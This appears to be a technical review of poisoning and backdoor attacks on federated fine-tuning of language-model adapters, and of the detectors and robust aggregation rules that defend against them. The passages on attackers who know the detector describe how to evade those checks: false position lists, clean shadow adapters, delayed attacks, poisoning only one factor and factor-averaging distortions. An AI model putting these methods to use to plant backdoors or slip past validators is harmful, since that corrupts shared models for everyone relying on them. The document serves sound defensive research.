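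Updates that help separately can also clash when merged. Suppose the model has one weight w, its loss is (w² − 1)², and w starts at 0. One peer proposes adding 1 and another proposes subtracting 1. Each update alone reduces the loss from 1 to 0, but their average leaves w at 0 and the loss at 1. This happened in practice when FDN merged several adapters and one of the skills disappeared. FDN rejected the merge and now sends each question to the adapter for its subject. Testing the merged update, as the voters do in the 2023 design, reveals a clash but not which contribution to remove. Validators could repeat the test with one update left out at a time, which would add one test per peer.

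Rare knowledge often scores badly because a broad test contains so little of it. Suppose 1% of the test texts concern a rare disease. An update lowers the loss on them by 0.5 and raises it by 0.01 on everything else. Its score is

0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0049

so the validator would reject an update that may be the only source of this knowledge. Gauntlet's authors assume that all peers train on similar random samples of text, which makes this less of a problem for them than for a group of specialised hospitals. Such a group could score each subject separately and decide beforehand how much loss in one it would accept for a gain in another.

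Separate scores also show harm that an average hides. In Usama and Qadir's tests, one anchored update meant to change 400 facts altered only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the envelope. But it changed about 90% of the answers to a group of questions about other entities, which it should have left alone.

A hidden trigger can escape all of these tests. If one text in a million contains the trigger, a random batch of 400 texts has a 0.04% chance of including an example. The loss on the other texts can still improve, so the update gets a good score. An audit for leakage can miss the trigger for the same reason, because it compares the two models only on the inputs it samples. Even if the sample includes an input with the trigger, that adds only one changed decision to the count, well within a 5% limit.

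## Finding poisoned and backdoored adapters

Ordinary tests can miss a hidden trigger, so validators who hold the submitted adapters can also look for evidence in the adapters' weights or in the model's answers to inputs chosen to expose an attack. The evidence they need to look for depends on the attacker's goal.

### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, for instance by training on wrong labels. This kind of poisoning is the easiest to notice because it raises the loss on held-out text.

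Other attackers want to bias the model so that it still answers most questions well but slants its answers on some topic or complies with harmful requests. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had ten clients fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on chat logs, with up to half of them training on harmful material instead. With two such clients, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, as judged by another language model, fell from 75.8% to 20.8%, while its score on a general conversation test rose from 2.72 to 3.18. A validator that tested only usefulness would have accepted these updates, but testing the model on a few harmful requests would have exposed them.

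A backdoor is harder to expose without its trigger. Researchers have tested most detectors against just one of these three kinds of attack, so a good result is weak evidence that a detector works against the other two.

### A reversed product made of ordinary factors

Suppose again that each factor is a single number. Some honest peers hold (B, A) = (1, 1) and others hold (−1, −1), so every honest update, the product BA, is +1. A bad peer sends (1, −1). Its B matches the first group's and its A matches the second's, so a server that checks the factors separately finds nothing unusual. But their product is −1, the opposite of the honest update.

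Opposite signs are again an extreme case, but larger matrices allow subtler versions. If a peer swaps two rows of A, the matrix keeps its size and entries, but each swapped row is multiplied by the wrong column of B.

Dong and colleagues built an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning that exploits this weakness. Ten clients fine-tuned five models on Dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers, and the server averaged the factors separately. Two of the clients were malicious and did not coordinate. They kept each factor within the normal range of variation while pulling the averages towards an adapter they had prepared.

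The results table reports BLEU and perplexity. BLEU measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Model | BLEU, clean | BLEU, attacked | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, attacked | Malicious answers, clean | Malicious answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 14.9 | 30.4 | 1.43% | 6.55% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 21.6 | 33.7 | 0.39% | 3.66% |
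| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 18.0 | 38.0 | 3.13% | 5.13% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 21.3 | 70.1 | 0.32% | 5.60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.00% | 0.67% |

In the paper's table, BLEU fell in three models, stayed the same in LLaMA-33B and rose in LLaMA-13B. The introduction instead gives a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 for LLaMA-13B. In the table, 0.71 is the score of the attacked LLaMA-7B, so the introduction's figure may come from the wrong column. The headline reduction of "up to 14.5%" matches the introduction's figures, but the largest fall in the table is 25%, for ChatGLM-6B.

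The rise in malicious answers is more consistent, appearing in all five models, but most answers still contained no malicious content. Dong and colleagues highlight an 833% increase, which is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% in LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering. Perplexity also rose by more than half in four of the five models, so a validator that measured fluency might well have detected the attack.

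Dong and colleagues tested three defences that look only at the submitted numbers:

- A limit on each factor's distance from the average, set at 2.5 standard deviations, caught no malicious clients and flagged no honest ones.
- FoolsGold, a reputation scheme designed against Sybil identities, caught 1.2% and wrongly flagged 2.1%.
- Spectral Signatures, which searches for unusual directions in the updates, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65%.

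The distance limit may have been a poor test. If the standard deviation was calculated from all ten submissions, two attackers whose updates were equally far from the average could never be more than √5 (about 2.24) standard deviations from it. A limit of 2.5 would then have missed them however large their updates were. FoolsGold also had little to detect, because the two attackers worked independently.

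### Would checking the product be enough?

Dong and colleagues suggest checking the product as well as the factors, but they did not test this defence. Checking the product would catch the reversed update in the scalar example. They worry that computing products would cancel part of LoRA's savings, but the server can measure and compare the products without building the full matrices, which weakens this objection.

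A larger problem is that factor averaging does not merge the products that the server would check. Suppose nine honest peers send (1, 1) and a bad peer sends (−10, −0.1). The bad peer's product is 1, just like everyone else's. But the averages are

B̄ = (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1 and Ā = (9 − 0.1)/10 = 0.89

so the merged change is −0.089 instead of 1. The bad peer has cancelled the group's work and slightly reversed it with a product that passes the check. A server that averages factors would have to limit the factors too. It's simpler to merge the composed updates exactly and to check those same updates.

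Even then, an attacker can keep its product within the range of honest products and shift the adapter slightly in every round. Gradient Assembly Poisoning took 33 to 42 rounds to reach its target, depending on the model, compared with 54 to 82 for ordinary data poisoning. The server would have to compare the canonical adapter with versions from many rounds earlier to notice this drift. It would then have to determine what the drift does, because honest training also moves the adapter steadily in one direction. An update of ordinary size and direction can also contain a backdoor.

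### Detectors that read the adapter

Four detectors go beyond simple size limits. They use different signals, and their published results are hard to compare because only one set includes separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms.

| Detector | What it reads | Attack in the test | Bad updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Values in the attention adapters | Backdoors, 6 of 20 peers | Overall accuracy 98.3–100% | No separate figure |
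| Safe-FedLLM, final update | Change in B, first layer | Harmful data, 3 of 10 peers | 100% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, every step | The same | The same | 98–100% | 4.8–11.8% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow adapter | The same, in a second adapter | The same | 100% | 0% |
| Horus | Singular values of A | Attacks that lower accuracy, 2 of 10 peers | No figure | No figure |
| IndexGuard | Positions of the largest changes | Backdoors, 6 of 30 peers | Overall accuracy 98.2–100% | No separate figure |

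PEFTGuard is a classifier trained on PADBench, a labelled collection of clean and backdoored adapters. According to Dogani and colleagues, who compare it with their own method, it uses features taken from an adapter's values in the attention layers. It was almost always right in their comparison. But a validator needs to see every adapter's values to use it, which rules out secure aggregation. Dogani and colleagues also object that a suitable labelled collection is rarely available for models that change quickly.

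Safe-FedLLM also relies on labelled examples. Before the joint training begins, the server trains a simple classifier on updates from known good and known bad clients. It takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer, scales it to length 1, and calls the result x. The classifier returns

s = σ(a·x + c)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and a and c are learned from the examples. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious. The server then reduces the client's weight in the average instead of excluding it outright. Because of the scaling, the score depends on the direction of the change in B and ignores its size.

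Tao and colleagues apply this classifier to the final update, to every local training step, or to a "shadow" adapter that each client trains only for the check. The shadow version worked best. With three malicious clients out of ten, Llama-3.1-8B handled 77.1% of harmful requests safely under the shadow version, 66.0% under the final-update version, and 14.8% without a defence.

The detection rates seem to come from only 20 malicious and 40 honest submissions, which is what three clients per round would produce in the first 20 of the 100 rounds. Even with no false alarms in 40 independent submissions, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 7%. The classifier's training and test examples came from different entries in the same chat logs and harmful data sets. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that clients must start from the same random values as the classifier's examples, and that a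 classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another.

Horus, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, propose, reads the other factor. They found that A stayed steadier than B when clients had different data and when some were malicious. Horus therefore takes the singular values of A, which show how strongly the matrix acts in each of its r main directions, and asks how concentrated they are. It computes

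R = (sum of the k largest singular values) / (sum of all r)

along with the entropy H, which is high when the values are similar and low when a few dominate. If A had two singular values of 9 and 1, the larger would hold 90% of the total. With values of 5 and 5, it would hold half. Each client's score combines how far R and H lie from that round's averages, and the server excludes clients above the 95th percentile.

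In one test with CIFAR-10 images, the merged model reached 48.4% accuracy when the server used A for detection, 37.6% when it used B, and 39.8% when it used both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to false alarms caused by B, which is more volatile. Horus gave the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of data set, attack and unevenness of the data. However, these were image classifiers with different architectures, and all six attacks aimed to lower accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors in language models.

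Safe-FedLLM's success with B is consistent with this finding, because its clients shared one base model and its classifier was trained on labelled examples. A stays steady partly because LoRA starts B at zero, and A hardly changes while B is still close to zero. Horus would give every peer the same score in FFA-LoRA, because all peers share a frozen A.

IndexGuard, from Dogani and colleagues, needs neither labelled examples nor the adapter's values.

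1. Each peer lists the positions of the K numbers that changed most in the adapters of the query and value matrices, two of the matrices in each attention layer.
2. The server calculates the share of positions that each pair of peers has in common: overlap = |S_i ∩ S_j| / K.
3. It groups peers whose lists overlap, and treats the largest group as honest.
4. It excludes any smaller group whose members overlap unusually strongly with each other. The remaining peers send their updates through secure aggregation.

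The idea is that peers who train on the same trigger change many of the same numbers, while honest peers with varied data overlap less. The difference is small. In one example with nine attackers among 30 peers, pairs of attackers shared 28% to 41% of their positions, and pairs of honest peers shared 24% to 33%. The server can still tell the groups apart because it compares averages over many pairs.

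When 6 of 30 peers are bad, a detector that flagged nobody would still be right about 80% of them, so accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. IndexGuard's accuracy of 98.2% or more is still far above that baseline. But for one news data set, Dogani and colleagues report identical results, down to the standard deviations, for groups of 20, 25 and 30 peers. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so some of these figures are probably mislabeled.

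Excluding the flagged peers kept the triggers' success rate low, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news, because the group lost the useful part of those peers' data.

### Testing with candidate triggers

A validator can try to trigger the backdoor instead of inspecting the adapter's weights. It takes ordinary inputs with known answers, adds a suspected trigger to each, and counts how many of the model's answers change to the same wrong one. It then repeats the test with harmless text of similar length in place of the trigger, and with the previous canonical adapter in place of the new one. Without these comparisons, the validator could mistake a natural effect for a backdoor. For example, adding a cheerful sentence to a film review may properly change the model's judgement of it.

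A validator can easily confirm a strong trigger once it has guessed it. If the trigger works 90% of the time, the chance that it changes fewer than five answers out of ten is about 1 in 7,000. Testing 1,000 candidates on ten inputs each takes 10,000 runs of the model per adapter. That is practical for a small model, but it covers very few possible triggers, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs alone.

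Some triggers are grammatical or stylistic patterns rather than fixed words. Dogani and colleagues tested a particular grammatical structure and a biblical writing style, as well as rare words and an inserted sentence. A validator could rewrite its test inputs in several styles, but these would need to include the one the attacker chose.

T-Miner and PICCOLO search for triggers automatically. T-Miner generates probe texts to expose a trigger, and PICCOLO analyses a model for complex triggers. In Dogani and colleagues' comparison on text classification, T-Miner identified 50% of cases correctly, no better than chance, and PICCOLO identified 76%. Both tools are designed for complete classifiers, which may explain part of their poor performance on adapters.

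The timing of the test also matters. In one experiment with three attackers among ten peers, the merged model responded to the trigger 16.7% of the time after the first round and 82.9% after the fifth. A validator that tests only the merged adapter may therefore miss the backdoor in the first round. Testing each submission before the merge should reveal the backdoor more clearly, since honest updates have not yet diluted it, but it requires a separate set of runs for every peer.

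A positive result is useful because anyone can repeat it with the same trigger and adapter, but a negative result rules out only the triggers that the validator tried.

### Attackers who know the detector

Once a detector's design is public, attackers can change their behaviour to avoid it. Dogani and colleagues tested a peer that trains a poisoned adapter but sends IndexGuard a partly false list of positions. The first column shows how many of the positions that differ between the clean and poisoned lists came from the poisoned one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector ranks good and bad peers no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

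| Share taken from the poisoned list | Detection accuracy | AUC | Trigger success after 10 rounds, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.55 | 55.1% |
| 30% | 77.7% | 0.69 | 62.6% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 0.94 | 66.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 82.4% |

Dogani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between hiding and attacking effectively. But a trigger that works 55% of the time is a serious backdoor, and the detector was nearly useless against it. It's also unclear why the attack should weaken at all, because the false list is used only for screening, not in the merge.

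A proposed zero-knowledge proof would show that the list matches the adapter. A prototype took about 4 seconds to create a proof and under a second to check it, but the adapter it covered had only 32 numbers, whereas real ones have millions. The proof would also not stop an attacker from training an adapter whose largest changes really resemble those of honest peers.

Safe-FedLLM's best version has a similar weakness. Each client trains its own shadow adapter, which the server never merges, so a malicious client could train the shadow on clean data and poison the adapter it submits. The final-update version avoids this problem because it checks the submitted adapter. However, the classifier becomes less reliable as the model changes, so Tao and colleagues fix each client's weight after round 20 in both the final-update and every-step versions. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds could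 then attack for the remaining 80 without losing influence.

An attacker can evade Horus by leaving A alone and poisoning B. Reversing the sign of A leaves its singular values unchanged, so the reversed product from the scalar example would also pass. After screening, Horus gives more weight to clients whose main direction agrees with the group's, but it ignores the sign of that agreement, so an A that points exactly the opposite way gets full weight.

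### Unseen triggers and unusual honest peers

A classifier trained on known attacks may miss a new one. This is a concern for PEFTGuard and even more for Safe-FedLLM, which Tao and colleagues tested only on harmful data without triggers. IndexGuard does not require knowledge of the trigger, but its main rule measures overlap within a group, so it can flag attackers only when at least two leave similar traces.

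Attackers who use different triggers are also harder to group. Dogani and colleagues added a rule that flags small groups that have little in common with the majority. With two or three types of trigger in use at once, accuracy ranged from 90% to 100% and the AUC from 0.833 to 1.000.

The added rule increases the risk to honest peers. Three hospitals that treat the same rare disease might overlap strongly with each other and weakly with everyone else, so they would look suspicious on both counts. Even if no group meets either condition, the extended version excludes the group least like the majority, so it would exclude honest peers when nobody is attacking, provided the server sorts the peers into more than one group. Horus would also exclude honest clients. Among ten clients, the highest score is normally above the 95th percentile, so the server would exclude one client per round whether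 or not any are malicious. With two attackers, it would miss at least one each round.

When Dogani and colleagues gave peers very different mixes of news categories, accuracy on rare-word triggers fell slightly, from 99.1% to 97.2%. But all peers were still learning the same four-way classification, so a group whose members train on different subjects would be a harder test.

False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one peer in 100 is malicious, and a detector catches it while wrongly flagging 5% of honest peers. The detector then flags about six peers, five of them honest. A group could test flagged adapters more thoroughly and exclude a peer only if those tests find harm. This would protect unusual peers, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger might pass the extra tests.

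### When honest peers carry the poison

All of this assumes that the poison comes from a few identifiable peers. *ProtegoFed* addresses the case where this assumption fails because many honest peers hold poisoned examples, perhaps from a shared public source.

A backdoor may need very little poisoned data. In Dogani and colleagues' basic experiment, two of ten peers poisoned 5% of their data, and the trigger ended up working almost every time. If all peers held equal amounts of data, only 1% of the group's examples were poisoned. Spreading those examples evenly, so that each peer had 1%, would to a first approximation produce the same average push towards the backdoor.

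A detector that searches for a malicious peer fails in this case because every peer carries the same faint trace. IndexGuard works only when a minority of peers overlap more than the rest, and reputation scores cannot distinguish peers that have all behaved equally well. Even if a detector recognised the trace, the server could not exclude every affected peer without ending the training.

PEFTGuard compares an adapter with known examples instead of with other peers' adapters, so it could still work in principle, though the signal would be weaker. IndexGuard's results suggest that detection becomes harder as attackers poison less of their data. For an inserted sentence, its AUC fell from 1.000 when attackers poisoned 20% of their data to 0.985 when they poisoned 5%. Dogani and colleagues did not test smaller amounts.

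Looking for poisoned examples is a better defence than looking for poisoned peers. Each peer can search its own data before training, so it doesn't have to share private records. Validators can also run trigger tests on the merged adapter, where the peers' small contributions to a backdoor add up. If they find a backdoor, the provenance records may show which data sources the affected peers had in common.

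## Aggregation rules that tolerate bad updates

Detectors miss some bad updates, so a coordinator also needs an aggregation rule that limits the damage those updates do. An aggregation rule is Byzantine-robust if its result stays close to the average of the honest peers' updates, no matter what a limited number of bad peers send.

Suppose n peers submit updates x_1 to x_n, at most f of them are bad, and the honest updates average h. A common definition calls a rule robust if, for every possible set of submissions,

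‖result − h‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖x_i − h‖² over the honest peers)

where κ is a constant that depends on the rule and on the share of bad peers. Nothing on the right-hand side comes from the bad peers, so they cannot push the result past this limit by sending larger numbers. The limit does depend on how much the honest peers differ. If they all send the same update, the rule has to return exactly that update.

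### Six rules on one example

Suppose each update is a single number and five peers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The four honest updates average 1.0, but the plain mean of all five is 20.8.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the submitted values for each entry of the update and takes the middle one, here 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the bad peer had sent a million. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each entry and averages the rest:

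(1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 ≈ 1.03

Both rules treat each entry separately, so they can return an update that resembles none of the peers' updates. If three peers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median is (0, 0, 0), which discards all three contributions.

Krum instead picks one whole update. It gives each peer the score

score_i = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to x_i

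and returns the update with the lowest score. With five peers and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The peers at 1.0 score 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the bad peer scores about 19,582, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps four here, it returns the honest average.

Krum measures distance over the whole update, so it can miss large errors in a few entries. The Qwen adapter described earlier has about 40 million entries. If honest values vary around their average with standard deviation σ in each entry, a typical honest update lies about 6,350σ from the average. An update that matched the average in every other entry could be wrong by almost that much in a single entry and still be no farther from the average than a typical honest update. Bulyan, a later rule, therefore selects updates with Krum and then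 limits each entry with a median.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) credit Krum to Blanchard and colleagues (2017), and the median and trimmed mean to Yin and colleagues (2018).

Norm clipping keeps every peer in the average but shrinks updates longer than a limit C:

x_i → x_i × min(1, C/‖x_i‖)

With C = 2, the 100 becomes 2 and the mean is 6/5 = 1.2. A bad peer can still use its whole allowance to push in the opposite direction from everyone else. Centred clipping reduces this problem by limiting how far each update lies from a running centre v, such as the previous round's result:

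v → v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

If v starts at 0.8 and τ is 0.5, the bad peer's difference of 99.2 shrinks to 0.5. The five differences then sum to 1.3, and the new centre is 0.8 + 1.3/5 = 1.06. The weakness is that the next round starts from this shifted centre, so small pushes in the same direction can add up.

The last rule scales every update to length 1, averages them, and keeps only the sign of each entry:

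step = η × sign((1/n) Σ x_i/‖x_i‖)

where η is the learning rate. All five numbers in the example become +1, so the step is +η. Gauntlet merges its full-model updates in a similar way. The rule removes any advantage from sending a huge update, but a peer can still concentrate its length in a few entries. Suppose fifteen peers each submit 40 million entries, and the fourteen honest ones agree on every sign and spread their length evenly. The fifteenth could still reverse the sign of roughly 200,000 entries, or 0.5% of the total, although none of them could move by more than η.

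### What the rules assume

All six rules need more honest peers than bad ones. If three peers send 1 and three send 5, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which group is honest. Several rules also need the group to estimate the maximum number of bad peers before training starts, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out for Krum and Multi-Krum. If the estimate is too high, the rule discards more honest work, and if it is too low, the rule can fail badly. For example, with submissions of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 100 and 100, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end returns 34.

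The peers must also be independent. Four honest peers outvote one bad peer, but if the bad peer registers five times, it submits five of the nine values and can set the median.

Finally, honest peers need to have similar data. Suppose four honest peers send 0, 0, 0 and 5, because only the last one has records of a rare disease. The mean is 1.25, but the median, trimmed mean and Krum all return 0. The last peer's update has no effect although nobody attacked, and the same will probably happen in the next round, because the model still hasn't learned from those records. Norm clipping at 2 keeps part of the update and returns 0.5, but it would keep just as much of an attack.

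Being close to the honest average also doesn't make the result safe, because a backdoor can fit in an update of ordinary size.

### Why honest differences limit every rule

The coordinator receives the same four numbers whether the peer that sent 5 is an honest specialist or an attacker. If the peer is an attacker, the right answer is 0, the average of the other three numbers. If it is honest, the right answer is 1.25, the average of all four. Any number the rule returns is therefore wrong by at least 0.625 in one of the two cases.

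The same argument gives a general limit. Let a share δ of the peers send c and the rest send 0. The two possible right answers are 0 and δc, so any rule is wrong by at least δc/2 in one of the cases. If everyone is honest, the variance of the updates is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)c². Substituting this into the squared error gives

(δc/2)² = δζ² / (4(1 − δ)) ≥ δζ²/4

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a lower bound of order δζ² on the error of training as a whole. For any training algorithm, there is a set of peers, at most a share δ of them bad, with which the error is at least this large. More computation or more rounds cannot reduce the error below this bound, because a bad peer can invent data and send exactly what an honest owner of that data would have sent. The paper also analyses a method whose error is of order δζ² + 1/T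 after T rounds when gradients have no sampling noise, so the lower bound cannot be raised in general.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reaches a similar result by considering two overlapping groups of n − f peers, either of which could be the honest one. The coordinator cannot tell which group is honest, and no model can suit both. The unavoidable excess loss rises with f/(n − f), the ratio of bad peers to honest ones.

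Two newer papers show that a rule can meet the definition of robustness and still lead training to a wrong answer. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems that have different best answers but for which a robust rule returns the same result. A method that relies on that result must be wrong on at least one of them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives an example with two honest workers. In a simple case, their gradients at a weight x are x + 1 and x − 1. The average is x, so training should settle at 0. A rule that always returns x + 0.2 meets the definition with κ = 0.04, but training under it settles at −0.2 however long it runs.

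Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, reduces the problem by making the submissions more alike. It randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Honest peers with unusual data then stand out less. But one bad peer corrupts its whole group's average, so with groups of two the share of bad inputs can double.

The limit applies when the coordinator can use only the submissions. FLTrust, which *FedLNS* (2026) describes, adds a reference update trained on trusted data held by the server, and scores peers by how closely their updates match it. In the hospital example, this would help only if the trusted data included the rare disease. Otherwise the reference would probably match the three peers who sent 0.

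### Which part of an adapter to compare

Applying a robust rule to the factors B and A separately can make an attack succeed. Suppose two honest peers send (B, A) = (1, 1), two send (−1, −1), and one bad peer sends the reversed update from the last section, (1, −1). The median of the B values is 1 and the median of the A values is −1, so the merged product is −1, even though the product is 1 for all four honest peers. Taking the median of the five products instead gives the correct value, 1.

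If all peers share a frozen A, as in FFA-LoRA, the coordinator can safely compare B alone. Even an entry-by-entry median works, because multiplying the median of the B matrices by A gives an adapter of the original rank. But freezing A makes the adapter less expressive, and *FLoRIST* (2025) notes that FFA-LoRA does not natively support peers with different ranks.

When both factors train, the rule should apply to the change in their product since the last round, B_iA_i − BA, where BA is the canonical adapter. A limit on the size of B_iA_i itself would be too loose. If the canonical adapter has length 10 and an honest round changes it by 0.1, a peer could submit the adapter's negative, which also has length 10 but is a change of 20.

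Krum and both kinds of clipping need only distances and lengths, which the coordinator can calculate from inner products of the thin factors. For ten peers' adapters plus the canonical one, and a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, this takes about 138 million multiplications, compared with about 2.7 billion to build the ten peers' full products.

The coordinate-wise median needs those full products, and its result may not fit in an adapter. The three matrices

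[1 1; 1 1], [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]

all have rank 1, but their entry-by-entry median is [1 0; 0 1], which has rank 2. At realistic sizes, the coordinator would have to compress the result, and compression can move it away from the median. For adapters with two trainable factors, rules based on distance are therefore a better fit.

An aggregation rule that compares the right quantity can still miss bad updates. Tao and colleagues report that traditional statistical defences fail when peers fine-tune adapters. The malicious peers in their study trained in the ordinary way on harmful material, which can produce updates of normal size and spread.

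### Learning the weights during training

Parsa and colleagues replace fixed rules with weights that the server learns along with the model. Their method, FedLAW, tries to minimise

Σ w_i f_i(θ)

where f_i is peer i's loss and θ stands for the model's weights. The peers' weights w_i add up to 1, none may exceed a limit t, and at most s of them may be above zero. With s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), the server has to exclude f peers and count the rest equally. Looser limits allow unequal weights. Each update takes two exchanges.

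1. Peers send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to build a trial model.
2. Peers report their loss and gradient on the trial model.
3. The server shifts weight towards peers whose losses and gradients fit the shared improvement, keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to meet the limits.
4. It applies the original gradients to the model with the new weights.

In the experiments, 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious, trained small image classifiers on uneven data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy when 40% of clients trained on flipped labels, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best older rule. With more uneven data and 40% of clients sending reversed gradients, FedLAW scored 59.4% and the next best rule 56.2%, while centred clipping failed to converge. Against an attack designed to stay within the normal spread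 of honest updates, FedLAW only matched the strongest older rules.

The second exchange adds traffic, though Parsa and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for much of it. The server also depends on losses that peers report themselves; a separate theorem covers false reports. The main proof requires n ≥ 2f + 2 and assumes that no bad update is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. The error bound still contains terms for the differences between honest peers, as the lower bound implies it must.

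These proofs cover gradients of an ordinary list of parameters. They might carry over to a single trainable factor whose loss is smooth enough, but the paper neither proves a result for the product BA nor tests adapters. FedLAW would not help the specialist hospital either. Suppose each peer's loss is the squared distance between the model and its preferred value of 0, 0, 0 or 5. If the server keeps three peers, it can reduce the weighted loss to zero by excluding the peer that prefers 5 and setting the model to 0.

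### Scoring groups of adapters

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, designed a weighting method for adapters. The server calculates each peer's composed change and links the peer with those whose changes are most similar. An ordinary graph links peers in pairs, but a hypergraph can link a whole group at once. A small neural network passes information between peers in the same group and learns to predict who belongs with whom. A peer gets a high inconsistency score ζ_k if the network predicts its links badly or if its position has jumped since the previous round. Its weight in the merge is then proportional to

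p_k × exp(−ζ_k/τ)

where p_k is its share of the training examples and τ controls how sharply the penalty grows.

Five honest and two malicious peers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (1.2 billion) to sort news articles and questions by topic. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 rounds.

| Rule | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Questions, Qwen | Questions, Llama |
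|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| FoolsGold | 88.0 | 89.6 | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| FLTrust | 87.5 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
| Hypergraph method | 89.0 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 66.5 |

The hypergraph method beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The comparison leaves out plain averaging and training without attackers, so it's unclear how much damage the attack would have done or how much of it the method prevented. The weights given to each peer on the news task are more informative. Multi-Krum sometimes gave a malicious peer a full share of about 0.20. FoolsGold suppressed both malicious peers but also excluded an honest one for most of the run. The hypergraph method kept the malicious peers' weights near zero and all five honest peers' weights positive.

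However, the server judges the composed changes but then averages the factors, so a peer whose composed change looks normal can still distort the merge, as in the last section. The paper's threat model would allow this, since it only requires attackers to keep their composed change small. It is also unclear what the experiments tested, because the network's input is the composed changes in the description of the method but the flattened low-rank update in the description of the experiments.

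The difference also affects how much computation is needed. A network that reads every entry of one 4096 by 4096 matrix would need over a billion weights, even if its first layer were only 64 units wide. Li and colleagues analyse the running time but do not prove any limit on the error that bad peers can cause.

### Noisy labels and contaminated peers

Some bad updates come from honest peers with badly labelled data. *Towards Robust Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Federated Learning* (Fang and Ye, 2025) addresses this case with a method called RFedLR. Each peer identifies the parameters that are most sensitive to wrong labels and updates parameters selectively. The server then weights the adapters by their importance and stability. In Fang and Ye's experiments, RFedLR was more accurate than existing methods on noisy data. They did not design it for malicious peers, who could skip the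 local steps.

CLAIR, from He and colleagues, includes proofs about low-rank updates. It assumes that honest peers' adapters respond to nearly the same input directions, meaning that their A factors share a row space, while their B factors may differ. CLAIR treats a peer whose adapter breaks this pattern as contaminated, whether the peer is malicious or has an unrelated task.

1. The server subtracts the peers' adapted weight matrices from each other in pairs. The base model cancels, so the server doesn't need to know it.
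2. It splits the differences into a low-rank part, which shows the shared input directions, and a part concentrated in a limited number of pairs.
3. It measures how much of each difference lies outside the shared directions. A peer is accepted if this remainder is small in its comparisons with at least half of the other peers.
4. Each accepted peer keeps its own weights within the shared directions and receives the accepted peers' average outside them.

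He and colleagues prove that, without noise, the server recovers the shared directions exactly. With noise, the error shrinks as 1/√K for K peers, and the probability of identifying the exact set of honest peers approaches 1. The proof guarantees detection only when most peers are honest and the contaminated peer's difference from honest peers lies partly outside the shared directions.

The proofs also require contaminated peers to be rare, and rarer still at higher adapter ranks. Even in the most favourable case, they allow one contaminated peer only if the number of peers, K, is greater than 32r, which is 64 at rank 2 and 512 at rank 16. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and CLAIR often worked well when they were not met.

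CLAIR was tested in simulations of linear models at rank 2 with twenty peers, 40% of them contaminated. With 10 by 10 matrices, it correctly classified every peer as contaminated or not, and the squared error was 0.65, compared with 1.13 when each peer trained alone. With 50 by 50 matrices, it more than halved the error but missed a quarter of the contaminated peers.

He and colleagues also trained adapters for a very small language model on a text-copying task, with nine honest peers and one contaminated peer. The table shows the honest peers' average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

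| Honest peers' tasks | Training alone | Average of all ten | Average of the nine honest peers | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 78.27% | 62.94% | 79.17% | 78.48% |
| Different | 77.77% | 75.96% | 76.96% | 77.90% |

CLAIR found the contaminated peer in both settings, but its gain over training alone was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. When the honest peers had different tasks, averaging was worse than training alone, even with a perfect list of which peers were honest.

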